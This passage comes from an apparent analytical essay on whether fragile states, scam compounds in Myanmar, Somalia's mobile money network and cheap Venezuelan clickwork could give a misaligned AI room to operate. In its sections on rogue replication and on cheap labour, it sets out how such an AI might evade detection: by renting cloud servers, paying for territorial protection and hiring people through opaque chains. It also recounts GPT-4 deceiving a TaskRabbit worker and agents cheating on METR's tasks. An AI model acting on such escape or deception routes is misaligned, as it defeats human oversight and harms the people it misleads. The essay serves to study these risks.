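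A fair test would need the same gang to attack a ministry that still used paper. Conti would have had little reason to attack one, since there would have been no digital files to lock. Paper gives a ministry some protection because it leaves little for a gang to hold for ransom, but citizens also go without quick refunds and searchable medical records.

The Costa Rica attack is also weak evidence about whether a government would notice an intruder. The finance ministry knew about the attack within about a week of the first probing, because ransomware gangs want their victims to know. A misaligned AI inside a treasury would have good reason to keep the treasury running, so there might be no disruption to reveal it.

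### An offline server in West Africa

The best-known example of protection by poor infrastructure involves a company and NotPetya, a Russian cyberweapon that spread around the world in 2017. It did about $10 billion of damage, according to Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018), which summarises an account by the journalist Andy Greenberg. NotPetya combined a break-in tool stolen from the US National Security Agency with one written by a French researcher (Columbia SIPA, 2022).

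One victim was Maersk, the Danish shipping company. Its ships' systems still worked, but it could not take on new cargo, and its port gates stayed shut. NotPetya had wiped the company's domain controllers, the servers that check users' identities. Maersk had about 150 of them, each holding a copy of the others' data so that the company could recover if one failed, but nobody had planned for losing them all at once. According to Bekker (2018), staff eventually found a working one in Ghana that a power cut had knocked offline before the attack. Maersk's head of security placed it in Lagos, Nigeria, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO says NotPeyta devastated several unnamed US firms*.

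Wherever it was, the server was as digital as the ones NotPetya destroyed. It survived because it was disconnected, and any company can get the same protection by keeping a backup offline.

Power cuts also protect a company like Maersk much better than they protect a poor state. Suppose a company keeps copies of the same data on 150 servers, each with a 1% chance of being offline at any given moment, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is offline is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%. For a ministry that keeps its only copy on one server in the capital, with an equally reliable power supply, the chance is 1%.

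### Somalia's private payment network

Ukraine and Costa Rica suggest that a state with few computers has less to lose. But the rest of the country can still depend heavily on computers, as in Somalia.

Most Somalis pay for things with mobile money, a balance held with a phone company that customers can send to each other from their phones. The World Bank's *Protecting Somalia’s growing mobile money consumers* estimated about 155 million transactions a month, worth $2.7 billion, or 36% of annual GDP. The estimate dates from 2018, though newer reports still repeat it. The dollar total counts the same dollar every time it changes hands.

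The state's own payment system is far smaller. It handled 1.4 million transactions worth $2.42 billion in all of 2025, according to the Central Bank of Somalia's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The private networks moved more than that in a single month of 2018. The state's system mostly settles accounts between banks, and its average payment was about $1,700. People use mobile money to buy food, and the average mobile payment was about $17.

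About 73% of Somalis over 16 used mobile money at least once a month in 2018 (PRI 2018). Omar's *Somalia's financial inclusion story* reports that a newer central bank survey found mobile money now reaches 87% of adults, and banks about 19%. Six companies had licences to run mobile money services at the end of 2025. The largest by far is Hormuud, a telecoms company whose service is called EVC Plus.

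Several failures have shown how much depends on that one service:

- In December 2016 daily business in Mogadishu, the capital, came to a standstill when EVC Plus had technical trouble, as Radio Dalsan's *Mogadishu activists at standstill as EVC PLUS service interrupted* (2016) reported.
- In August 2019 the platform crashed and cut off millions of people. Service came back, but the cause was not clear at the time, according to Hiiraan Online (2019).
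- In January 2026 Hormuud accused Kenyan troops of destroying its equipment in one rural area. Between 20,000 and 30,000 people lost the service during a severe drought, by the company's count in Dawan Africa's *Somalia's top telcom firm accuses Kenyan forces of network hub destruction*.

An attacker could therefore paralyse Somalia while ignoring its ministries. Somalis would also struggle to go back to cash the way Ukraine's engineers went back to manual control. People took up mobile money partly because so many banknotes were fake, and the central bank is still preparing to reissue the national currency. Dollar notes could replace some mobile payments, but probably not all 155 million a month.

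But Hormuud may protect its network better than the government could. Its mobile money service, EVC Plus, is one of ten in the world certified by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, according to Garowe Online's *Hormuud Telecom re-certified by GSMA for secure mobile money services*. The certification included an independent assessment of fraud prevention, data protection and the service's ability to keep running.

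Somalia's central bank issued its first mobile money licence, to Hormuud, in February 2021, after the business had thrived for a decade without state regulation, according to Iazzolino and Stremlau's *War, Peace and the Circulation of Mobile Money Across the Somali Territories*. The IMF has praised the bank's progress since then, while Zawya's *Why Somalia's banks must consolidate* calls that progress gradual and under-resourced. The federal government's revenue in 2025, including foreign grants, was $920 million, about a third of the amount that moved through mobile money in one month of 2018.

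In 2025 Somalia's central bank launched a system for instant payments between banks. As of July 2026, the bank's governor still called connecting the mobile money companies the next major priority, according to Dawan Africa's *Somalia plans regional payment integration through instant payments system*. Until those companies are connected, most everyday payments will go through networks that the state does not run.

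### Somalia's visa breach

The clearest sign of how well the Somali government can detect an intruder comes from its visa application website, one of its few digital systems.

On 27 October 2025, Somaliland Chronicle's *Somalia's E-Visa System Vulnerability* reported that Somalia's e-visa site let anyone look up applicants' data without logging in and set no limit on the number of requests. The outlet is from Somaliland, a breakaway region with a motive to embarrass Somalia's government, but others soon reported a breach. On 13 November, the US embassy warned that hackers might have taken data, including home addresses, on at least 35,000 people and that the breach was ongoing, according to the BBC's *US and UK warn of major e-visa data breach in Somalia*.

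Somalia's immigration agency confirmed the breach on 16 November, 20 days after the first report. This was the government's first acknowledgement, and the defence minister had praised the visa system earlier that week, according to Al Jazeera's *Somalia confirms major data breach in electronic visa system* (2025). The agency moved the platform to a new website and did not say how many people the breach had affected, according to Africanews' *Somalia confirms cyberattack on e-visa system exposing travellers' data* (2025). It may have preferred not to disclose the number, or it may not have kept the logs needed to determine it.

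The late admission fits the idea that a state without security staff cannot see an intrusion, but officials may have known earlier and kept quiet. The next month, a web developer found that the replacement site also exposed applicants' data and told the authorities. A week later nobody had replied or fixed the flaw, according to Garowe Online's *New Somalia e-visa security flaw puts personal data of thousands at risk*. Better detection alone would not have helped in that case, because the government had already been told.

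The Ukrainian distributors took far longer to discover their intruders than Somalia took to admit its breach. But those intruders were much more skilled and were trying to stay hidden, so the two delays do not show which country was better at detecting intrusions.

### Why Somalis accepted mobile money

The third effect, that outside systems are more attractive where the state offers little, has the best evidence of the three. That evidence comes from the habits of most Somali adults over more than a decade, while the evidence on the other two comes from a handful of attacks. According to PRI, mobile money replaced cash because of fake notes, a lack of effective monetary regulation and little access to banks. Hormuud also made its service free at the point of use, according to Garowe Online's *Centring Somalia’s mobile money ecosystem in global debates*. People with working bank cards and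 banknotes that shops trusted would have had less reason to switch.

Kenya, which has a much stronger state than Somalia, also adopted mobile money on a large scale through a service called M-PESA, so state weakness was not essential to widespread adoption. Somalia was unusual in that a private payment network could become the country's main one before any regulator had licensed it.

The government eventually gained some control. For 14 years people could send money through EVC Plus without revealing their identities. In January 2026 Hormuud began to show the recipient's full name before each payment, and the government plans to tie every SIM card to a national identity number. Dawan Africa's *Somalia's mobile money giant embraces transparency with new customer feature* (2026) interprets the change as a sign that the state finally has some leverage. The government gained this control by regulating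 the network. Shutting it down would have been much harder, since most of the population would have had trouble paying for food.

Hormuud is a company with offices in Mogadishu and managers the government can summon, and nothing suggests that it hides its aims. A misaligned AI that ran payments or welfare could become popular the way Hormuud did, by working better than anything the state had. It would not need to break in, so security staff checking logs for intruders might find nothing wrong. The government could still switch it off safely if people had another way to get paid, as Ukraine's engineers had another way to close the breakers. But a state that adopts the system because it has nothing else will not have that fallback unless it builds one.

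## Scam compounds on Myanmar's border

Scam compounds are the closest thing criminals have built to Karnofsky's AI headquarters. They are guarded estates of offices and dormitories where workers defraud people around the world online. Kinetz (2025), in *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams, but the fraud goes on*, counted around 30 along Myanmar's border with Thailand.

The compounds' locations are well known. Researchers track their growth by satellite, Western governments have named their protectors in sanctions notices, and Chinese officials have inspected several of them from the Thai side of the border. In Kempkey and colleagues' terms, this nearly removes the observability and attribution problems but leaves the intervention problem.

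### Landlords and protectors

One of the first compounds was at Shwe Kokko, just north of the border town of Myawaddy. Its developers advertised it as Yatai New City, a "smart industrial city". According to Justice For Myanmar's *Who powered the expansion of cyber scams in Myawaddy?* (2025), the owner is a joint venture between She Zhijiang, a Chinese-born businessman, and the Karen Border Guard Force, a militia that is allied to Myanmar's army and holds 20% of the venture. Justice For Myanmar campaigns against the army, but it works largely from company records and satellite images.

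In 2020 Myanmar's elected government began investigating the project, and construction stopped. Weeks before the army seized power in February 2021, the militia reportedly agreed to lead military operations in the area in exchange for freedom to do business as it liked. Construction then resumed.

This sequence supports the claim about weak states better than most comparisons between countries do, because the government changed while the site and the militia stayed the same. Myanmar was hardly a strong state in 2020, and nobody knows how long the halt would have lasted, but the civilian government had tried to stop the project.

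C4ADS, a US research group, describes a similar pattern along the rest of the border (2025). The army lost control of large areas after the coup, and local armed groups worked with the Chinese criminal organisations that moved in. Saw Chit Thu, who leads the Border Guard Force, helped the organisations get land and security in Shwe Kokko.

The army's enemies also had stakes in the compounds. The Irrawaddy's *Contracts Reveal KNU Involvement in Notorious Myanmar Scam Center* (2024) links leaders of the Karen National Union (KNU), a rebel group, to KK Park, the most notorious compound. A KNU company also leased out the land for a smaller compound, Huanya. The KNU says it gave up the Huanya project in 2022, after learning of unlawful activity there. These overlapping interests may explain why KK Park escaped the fighting around it. The Irrawaddy's *Surrounded by Fighting, a Myanmar Crime Hub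 Is Oddly Unscathed* reported that nearby villages were wrecked while not one bullet hit the compound.

Estimates of the income from protecting the compounds vary widely. The United States Institute of Peace put the annual profits from Shwe Kokko at $192 million, split equally between the army and the militia. OCCRP's *Myanmar Militia Group at Center of Cyber-scam Network, Activists Say* reports an estimate that the compounds under the militia's control bring in $3.8 billion a year in revenue, of which the militia may receive more than $700 million. The militia says it is only a landlord, though it admits that some tenants have committed fraud and human trafficking.

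### Workers and revenue

At least 300,000 people work in scam operations across Southeast Asia, most of them in the Mekong region, according to a UN report summarised by UN Geneva (2026). An earlier UN report estimated that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar were being forced to run scams (UNOG Newsroom, *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia*). The UN warned that the total was hard to estimate because the business is secretive and the official response had gaps.

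Some workers go willingly, and the compounds offer luxuries to bosses and high earners. Recruiters lure many others with seemingly ordinary job offers, and the compounds then seize their documents and punish them for missing quotas. One trafficked man told reporters that he had four days to make each victim fall in love with him, while supervisors carried electric batons between the desks. The records he smuggled out list some 50,000 targets in a single month, according to DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026).

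The UN report cites estimates of $43.8 billion a year in revenue for the Mekong region and $64 billion worldwide, and cautions that profits are difficult to calculate. Researchers can trace some of the money through cryptocurrency records. The analytics firm Chainalysis found that one of the many companies renting space at KK Park had taken more than $100 million from victims in less than two years.

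### Cutting the power

The compounds expanded using electricity from Thailand and possibly from Myanmar's own grid. From 2019 to 2022, Myanmar's national power supply fell by 10%, but the supply to Karen State, where Myawaddy is, almost tripled, from around 20 megawatts to 58. Justice For Myanmar suspects that the army was selling power to the compounds, because the main scam sites grew brighter at night while residential areas grew darker.

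In 2023 Thailand cut the power to Shwe Kokko and KK Park at the request of Myanmar's embassy. The compounds switched to generators and bought much of the fuel from Thailand. Shwe Kokko added more than 100 structures between December 2022 and December 2024, and KK Park added more than 20 in ten months of 2024.

A bigger effort followed in early 2025, after traffickers lured a Chinese actor, Wang Xing, to Thailand with a fake job offer and took him to a compound. Under pressure from China, Thailand stopped supplying electricity, fuel and internet to parts of the border, and the militias freed around 7,000 people. Residents said the scam centres switched straight to generators. The Thai power lines had also supplied homes and clinics, so the cut quickly affected residents and patients.

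Building work at several compounds resumed within weeks, according to an AFP investigation in Space War. To replace the Thai internet lines, the compounds installed Starlink, the satellite service of the US company SpaceX, which has no licence in Myanmar. AFP photographed nearly 80 dishes on one roof at KK Park. Before February Starlink had too little traffic to appear on a regional registry's list of Myanmar's internet providers, but by July it was at the top of the list.

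That ranking covers every user in the country, so it does not measure the scammers' share. Human Rights Myanmar warned that a sweeping shutdown of Starlink would harm many people who had nothing to do with scams.

### The raids on KK Park and its neighbours

Myanmar's army raided the KK Park scam compound in October 2025 and began to demolish it. SpaceX cut off more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centres after AFP reported on them, according to TRT World's *Myanmar military demolishes 150 buildings in massive scam crackdown*.

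By 13 December the government claimed to have demolished 413 buildings at KK Park, with 222 remaining. The Center for Information Resilience, a London non-profit, had checked images of the first wave of demolition and found 31 buildings flattened and at least 78 more partly damaged, many with roofs and floors intact. Most of the compound still looked wholly or partly intact on 4 December, although its streets were empty.

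About 1,500 of the workers, whom Kinetz numbers in the tens of thousands, left through official channels in Thailand. Some of the others followed their bosses. One woman said her company had moved dozens of staff, along with computers and Wi-Fi equipment, to nearby Huanya to quickly resume a gold-investment scam aimed at older American men. More than 200 African workers went to another compound. C4ADS examined satellite images of 21 compounds and found construction or expansion during 2025 at 14 of them, including KK Park.

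On 21 November KNU fighters stormed Shunda Park, a compound on land held by a pro-government militia. They collected 604 phones along with computers and bank cards and gave them to Thai investigators. State television showed a steamroller crushing computers that the army had seized, and the army's newspaper denied that the army was destroying evidence. The KNU had a reputation to repair after the land contracts, but its raid gave investigators leads.

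### Relocation in 2026

The army announced in July 2026 that it had demolished another 69 buildings at Shwe Kokko. Residents dismissed this as political theatre, according to Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns*.

That month the army also told the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army (DKBA), another Karen armed group, to expel the scammers on its land. Operators began to leave Kyaukkhet, south of Myawaddy, in mid-July. Karen News' *Telecom Scam Operations Relocate to Three Pagoda Pass Amid Crackdown Pressure* (2026) reported that within the month they were building new compounds at Three Pagodas Pass, another border crossing, with hundreds of workers on the job day and night.

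The compounds replaced their internet connections about as fast. In the remote hills south of Myawaddy, operators had paid 100,000 to 300,000 baht for a Starlink unit that normally sells for about 30,000. In July the service deteriorated and many units stopped working. By mid-August the compounds were using fibre-optic cables run from Myawaddy through active conflict zones, according to Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails*.

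Other cables came directly from Thailand. At Three Pagodas Pass, Thai authorities found one that ran 350 metres across the border from a village house and carried about six terabytes a day. A man there had earned about $20 a day for letting it pass through his home, according to Tom's Hardware's *Thai cops bust 'audacious' cross-border fiberoptic cable running to Myanmar scam compound*.

In September, shells and drones struck near compounds south of Myawaddy and forced the operators to move again, deeper into DKBA territory with DKBA soldiers as escorts, according to Burma News International's *Cyber Scam Operations Relocate to DKBA-Controlled Territory Amid Escalating Border Clashes*. War had helped the industry grow, but only where the fighting stayed away from the compounds.

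In December 2026 Thai police, the FBI and technology companies cut illegal internet connections to 40 scam centres in Myanmar, according to The Thaiger's *Thai police, FBI, Meta cut internet to Myanmar scam centres*. Kinetz had counted around 30 compounds on the Thai border a year earlier. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a scam centre, but they are no evidence that the number has fallen.

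The crackdowns did make the business more expensive and break up parts of it. Many bosses have moved from large estates to hotels, flats and villas. The Thaiger's *Myanmar police arrest 83 Thais in border hotel scam raid* reported that police found the 83 working on two floors of a hotel in Tachileik, a border town much further north. Other gangs have regrouped in the Middle East, Mexico and Eastern Europe, where they are harder to detect, according to an anti-scam industry group cited in The Thaiger's *Asia scam losses hit US$136.5 billion as gangs turn to AI* (2026). Pressure on the compounds has therefore made some of the business hard to observe again.

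### Why outsiders struggled

Outsiders have no undisputed jurisdiction or safe physical access around Myawaddy. Burma News International's *Telecom scam networks in Myawaddy Township preparing to resume operations after relocation* reported that scam operators have bought villagers' corn fields on land that the DKBA controls and the KNU lists in its land registry. The military government also claims authority there, as it does over the whole country.

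But the army and its militia also protected the Myawaddy compounds. They had the soldiers and access to close them but chose not to, and they were earning money from the tenants. Jason Tower, an expert on organised crime whom Kinetz interviewed, thought the army raided KK Park to relieve foreign pressure while keeping the business. Giving such a government more police or better equipment would not solve the problem, because it has a motive to keep the compounds open.

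Thailand, China and SpaceX could cut off supplies from outside, but the compounds had a substitute for each one. A complete blockade might have worked better, but it would also have seriously harmed everyone else in the area.

Outsiders had more success against the scam centres in northern Myanmar. From late 2023, the centres were severely disrupted by pressure from China and the defeat of a militia that had protected them, and China took back tens of thousands of its citizens. China also controls its side of the border tightly. A researcher who has worked on both borders since 2018 writes in The Standard's *Why online scam operations are flourishing in war-torn Myanmar* that the Thai border is much easier to cross, because refugees, aid workers and traders depend on it. Many of the northern operators moved to Myawaddy.

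Prosecutors can also go after the owners and their money. In October 2025 the United States charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with running scam compounds that used forced labour. It also moved to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoin that it already held, then worth around $15 billion. Prince Group denied wrongdoing. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China.

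The Prince Group case reached far more money than the Thai-led operation in December 2026, which froze about $6.8 million, and it didn't require sending anyone into a compound. But arresting Chen was easier than arresting a warlord, because Cambodia has a government that controls its territory and could hand him over once it decided to. Outsiders don't have that advantage when scam operators are tenants of a militia.

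### Power for AI chips

Bitcoin miners, who run specialised chips day and night as AI companies do, have already gone looking for cheap power in weakly governed places.

In northern Kosovo, where most people are Serbs and reject the government in Pristina, households did not pay for electricity for more than 20 years after the 1999 war. Cryptocurrency miners used this free electricity until Kosovo banned mining in 2022, during an energy crisis. In Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia with very cheap hydropower, mining contributed to blackouts and the authorities banned it too. Libya's subsidised electricity also attracted illegal mining. Much of the power used was never accurately metered, so any total would be a guess. The blackouts suggest that a large computing site on a weak grid is hard to hide from its neighbours.

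The figures for Karen State are firmer. If each AI chip needs 1.5 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 10 MW would run about 6,700 chips. The 38 MW that Karen State gained between 2019 and 2022 would run about 25,000 if nobody else used it. The largest AI data centres now draw close to 1,000 MW, about 100 times as much as the 10 MW site.

A modern AI chip can perform roughly 10^15 computing operations a second, ten times what Karnofsky assumed one human-level AI would need. At full efficiency, which real systems rarely approach, the site's 6,700 chips could run about 67,000 copies of such an AI. That would be on the scale of KK Park's workforce, but far fewer than in Karnofsky's scenario.

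Diesel generators would be a poor way to power a 10 MW site. A large generator burns about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so the site would need some 60,000 litres a day, or about two tanker lorries. Justice For Myanmar notes that bringing fuel through Myanmar's conflict areas involves security risks and payoffs. The chips would be even harder to get than the fuel. At $30,000 each, 6,700 of them would cost about $200 million, and most of the world's AI chips are in a few rich countries.

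### Rogue replication and rented servers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described a more general version of this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). In this scenario, an AI agent is running outside anyone's control, perhaps because somebody stole or released it. The agent earns money, honestly or by fraud, and spends it on compute to run more copies of itself, which then earn more. METR found no decisive barrier to the copies growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers, and it doubted that governments could reliably shut them down once they had spread across hidden groups of servers.

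Later tests have examined parts of this process in controlled settings. In RepliBench (2025), the UK AI Security Institute found that the best models of the time could do many of the component tasks but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. Newer models are much more capable. Such tests measure what a model can do when asked, not whether it would try to replicate on its own. There is some evidence that models are willing to break rules. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* recounts METR's observation that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

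A rogue AI could do all of this without a lawless territory. It could probably rent ordinary cloud servers more easily than it could buy chips, ship them to Karen State and pay a militia to guard them. Cloud companies already have the electricity and the chips, and the AI could hide among their millions of legitimate customers. Some scammers in Myanmar already route their connections through US cloud services to conceal where they are, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *How US tech is being used globally to scam Americans of billions*.

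Territory is most useful to an operation after it has been discovered. A cloud company can close an account as soon as it recognises misuse, whereas KK Park kept growing for years after it became widely known. An AI might therefore pay a militia a great deal for protection if it expected to be found, though it would have little use for one if it expected to stay hidden.

The scam syndicates, however, needed land mainly to house and confine thousands of people. An operation whose software can write the messages would not need dormitories. At the Bangkok summit in November 2026 where the anti-scam group described the gangs' new locations, its managing director said scammers were already using AI at every stage, from choosing targets to chatting with victims. If he is right, even the syndicates may soon need compounds less.

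## Online work in Venezuela's economic collapse

In Venezuela, foreign companies found hundreds of thousands of people willing to work from home for pennies, often without knowing what the work was for. An AI system that needed human labour might copy this arrangement more easily than that of the many scam compounds that hold their workers by force, since it would only have to post tasks and pay for them.

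The work was mostly data labelling. Software that learns to recognise pedestrians needs many pictures in which a person has marked the pedestrians. Companies known as platforms divide this work into small tasks, offer them online and pay workers for each one.

### How the platforms came to Venezuela

*How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (MIT Technology Review, 2022), by Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández, traces the boom in data labelling to the car industry. Around 2017, German carmakers began spending billions on self-driving cars and wanted labels that were at least 99% accurate. New platforms appeared that checked workers more closely than the older ones had.

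Venezuela's economy was collapsing at the same time. Oil prices had fallen, and hyperinflation was wiping out the value of wages paid in bolívares, the national currency. But many Venezuelans had degrees and an internet connection, and in better years the government had given computers to young people. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) dates the influx of Venezuelans onto the platforms to about 2017.

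Florian Alexander Schmidt, a German professor who studied the industry, told Hao and Hernández that this kind of work depends on both poverty and good infrastructure. That rules out many places on the OECD's fragility list, where people may be even poorer but have too little electricity or schooling to label images for a carmaker.

By mid-2018 an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, and they made up 75% of the workforce at each. The percentage is probably imprecise. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2019), the German foundation that published Schmidt's study, gives a similar figure, about 76%, for visitors to two of the platforms' websites, and some of those visitors may never have done a task.

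The US company Scale AI opened the platform Remotasks in 2017 and first looked for workers in the Philippines and Kenya. In 2019 it noticed more Venezuelans signing up and began recruiting them through referral codes and social media advertising. In early 2020 it invited some of them to join Remotasks Plus, which promised training, bonuses and a minimum hourly wage. Within a month the pandemic was keeping people at home, and membership grew.

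### What the work paid

Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues surveyed 214 data workers in Venezuela, 220 in Argentina and 477 in Brazil between 2020 and 2023 (*The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, 2025).

| | Venezuela | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data work is the main source of income | 75% | 31% | 34% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $70 | $83 | $112 |
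| Earnings go to necessities | 68% | 20% | 34% |
| University degree | 63% | 41% | 43% |

The Venezuelans earned the least and depended most on platform work. Argentina also had high inflation, but registered employees there earned an average of $614 a month, so most Argentine platform workers kept their other jobs and used the platforms to earn extra dollars.

The average wage in Venezuela was $138 a month, about twice what the data workers earned online. Global Voices' *Latin America* (2024) gives a more cheerful account, quoting a Venezuelan who said he could earn in one day what a $30 monthly salary paid. Both can be true, because local wages varied widely between years and employers, and a third of the Venezuelans surveyed had done fewer than ten tasks in a month. Dollars also kept their value as the bolívar fell.

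A Scale executive told Hao and Hernández that Venezuelans on Remotasks earned an average of a little over 90 cents an hour. Hernández, who was based in Venezuela, tried the platform and earned 11 cents in two hours, after completing a tutorial and 20 tasks.

*Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) describes one of the families Posada followed. Rogelio, a computing teacher, lost his income in the crisis, and his 13-year-old son discovered that they could earn money by labeling pictures of cars and streets. The boy made 18 cents for a few hours' work. In December 2020 a new kind of task, pointing out objects in people's homes, brought in $20 in a day. The task disappeared in early 2021, and the family's earnings fell below the $5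 a week that Hive required before it would pay anyone.

### Pay and account rules

A few months after Remotasks Plus began, Scale stopped paying for more than 60 hours a week. It cut bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed the programme in April. Many workers told Hao and Hernández that they never received their last payment, while Scale said its records showed no outstanding payments.

Appen, an older platform, sorted accounts into four levels. Tasks at the lower levels nearly disappeared, so newcomers earned next to nothing unless they bought someone else's account on an underground market. Accounts bought this way could be shut down. Suspended workers also lost access to any money still in their accounts. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan trained as an oil engineer who had moved to Colombia, was suspended for "dishonest answers". Appen's customer service agreed that the suspension was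 an administrative error, but it took her months to get the account back.

Another platform limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in its international projects, according to *Where does AI come from?* (2025), a study of data workers on three continents. The platform wanted a more diverse workforce and considered Venezuelans' work unsatisfactory. The researchers blamed power cuts, slow connections and old computers for the poor quality.

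The platforms may have waited until people depended on them and then cut pay. The order of events fits that explanation, but there are others. Workers were joining faster than tasks appeared, which would have pushed pay down anyway. Annotators in North Africa reported cuts too, telling Hao and Hernández that Scale had reduced their pay by more than a third within months.

Dependence made it harder for workers to leave. Fuentes installed an alarm that woke her at night when a task appeared, and she limited her walks to weekends after missing a $100 task while out on one. She was still grateful to Appen, which she credited with her survival. Workers like her have strong reasons not to ask awkward questions about an employer.

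### Unknown employers

Most of the Venezuelans Posada studied did not know whom they were working for or what the work was for, according to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026). That is normal in the industry. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes projects identified only by a nickname and workers who must sign a secrecy agreement before they start. Appen was one supplier to a secret US military unit called Big Safari, and gig workers in Africa helped the unit without knowing it.

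Workers in rich countries can know just as little about who their work is for. *Where does AI come from?* describes a French worker whose job was to check whether a voice assistant had understood people's requests. The client was a US technology company, separated from the worker by a Chinese platform, a Japanese website that advertised the job, a Spanish recruiter and an Italian contractor who managed the daily work.

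A misaligned AI could hire people through such a chain, and the workers would have no way to tell. The platform is better placed to notice, because it takes the client's money and sees all of the client's tasks together. Most of these platforms are companies outside Venezuela, so spotting a strange client depends more on their checks than on the Venezuelan state.

### Conditions in 2025 and 2026

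Recent evidence comes mainly from the press. *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them* reports that Fuentes, now 35, competes with thousands of others for tasks that pay 5 to 25 cents. Domani's *Non solo il petrolio. Caracas sarà il laboratorio del capitalismo digitale* also reports that demand for clickwork is shrinking as AI advances.

Platforms now recruit workers with expertise. Outlier, another Scale platform, advertises up to $180 an hour for US doctors who assess AI answers and up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania, according to Infobae. Its terms let it close an account immediately and without giving a reason, and Posada found the same wording in the 2021 Remotasks terms. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, he argues that such conditions are spreading even to doctors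 and lawyers.

American workers are better able to contest their treatment than Venezuelan workers are. Scale and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims in California over unpaid wages and expenses. They denied breaking the law, and a judge had not given final approval by mid-November 2026. Tubaro and colleagues describe Venezuela as a regulatory vacuum in which foreign platforms set the rules.

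### Recruitment for sabotage in Ukraine

Labelling cars is legal and mostly harmless, but people also accept anonymous offers of far worse work. The best figures on this come from Ukraine, where Russian intelligence services use messaging apps to recruit residents for arson, bombings and other sabotage.

Ukraine has detained more than 700 people recruited by Russia since spring 2024, according to Babel's *Since spring 2024, over 700 people recruited by the Russian Federation*. UNN's *Sabotage and terrorist attacks* reported that when the total was just over 600, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said about a quarter were minors. In another set of SBU figures, from the Ukrainian media group IMI, 22% were minors, 55% were unemployed and only 7% had earlier convictions. The youngest were 13, according to Ukrinform's *SSU*.

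These figures fit the idea that people without money are easier to hire, but they cover only the recruits who were caught. Adults with steady jobs may be better at avoiding arrest.

Many people refuse Russian recruitment offers. In December 2024 the SBU, Ukraine's security service, opened a chatbot for reporting them, and it received more than 5,000 reports within a year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts*. That is about eight reports for each of the 600 people detained by then. Nobody knows how many others ignored an offer, or accepted one and weren't caught.

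The SBU also said that it caught many recruits while they were still preparing and that the number of such crimes was falling. But by August 2026, police were warning that Russia had stepped up recruitment for terrorist attacks (Euromaidan Press, *From "easy money" to murder*, 2026). Ukraine has still been quite good at noticing these operations.

Peaceful countries have the same problem. In 2025 a British court jailed a man who had dealt online with Wagner, the Russian mercenary group, and organised an arson attack on a London warehouse on its behalf.

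### AI agents as employers

The best-known story of an AI system hiring a person dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released its model GPT-4, outside testers gave it a task that involved getting a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep software out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The testers set up the exercise and helped with the practical steps, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 could have hired anyone by itself.

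In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman opened where AI agents could routinely hire people. Within two weeks it claimed 539,000 registered workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every listing they could see on 20 February and found 303, offering a total of 12,049 places, or about one for every 45 workers the site claimed.

Mehta and Deshkumar found that 0.8% of the places were filled, though another count in their paper would make it 2.4%. One of the two researchers tried a small task, following an Instagram page, and sent in the proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

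It is also hard to say how many of the employers were AI agents. A third of the listings arrived through channels meant for software, but people can use those too. The site's labels don't settle the question, because it labeled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had used a software channel.

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined the listings again on 31 May. Of 779 listings that advertised a task, 404 had already been cancelled. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot, and these came from 20 displayed names. Two rival sites had one listing in total. The study has no payment data, so it cannot show how much of this work anyone did.

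So far, far more people have offered to work for AI agents than agents have hired, so a shortage of willing people does not seem to be limiting this market. RentAHuman found its half a million people in more than 100 countries without relying on economic collapse.

### What cheap labour is worth to an AI

At 90 cents an hour, $1 million would pay about 550 people to work 2,000 hours each over a year. An international survey that Tubaro and colleagues cite found that data workers in North America earned an average of $4.70 an hour. At that rate, $1 million would pay just over 100 people. The two rates come from different years and platforms, but an AI system with $1 million could build a workforce in either place.

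Rich countries supply fewer people at the lowest rates. Schmidt found European and US workers only in niches, or as hobbyists who did not need the money, according to the German science news service idw. *Where does AI come from?* reports that more than two-thirds of the data workers surveyed in France had another job. Such people can turn down a suspicious task more easily than a Venezuelan whose family depends on the work for food. The paper also reports that Venezuelans accepted some of the riskiest tasks, such as selling sets of selfies for face recognition at $3 to $5, despite worrying about what would happen to the pictures.

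But AI systems increasingly do the online work that Venezuelans sold so cheaply. An AI would have more use for people who can do physical tasks, which made up nearly half of the RentAHuman listings in May. Physical work depends on where the worker lives, so even at a very low rate, an engineer in Caracas can't sign for a delivery in Rotterdam.

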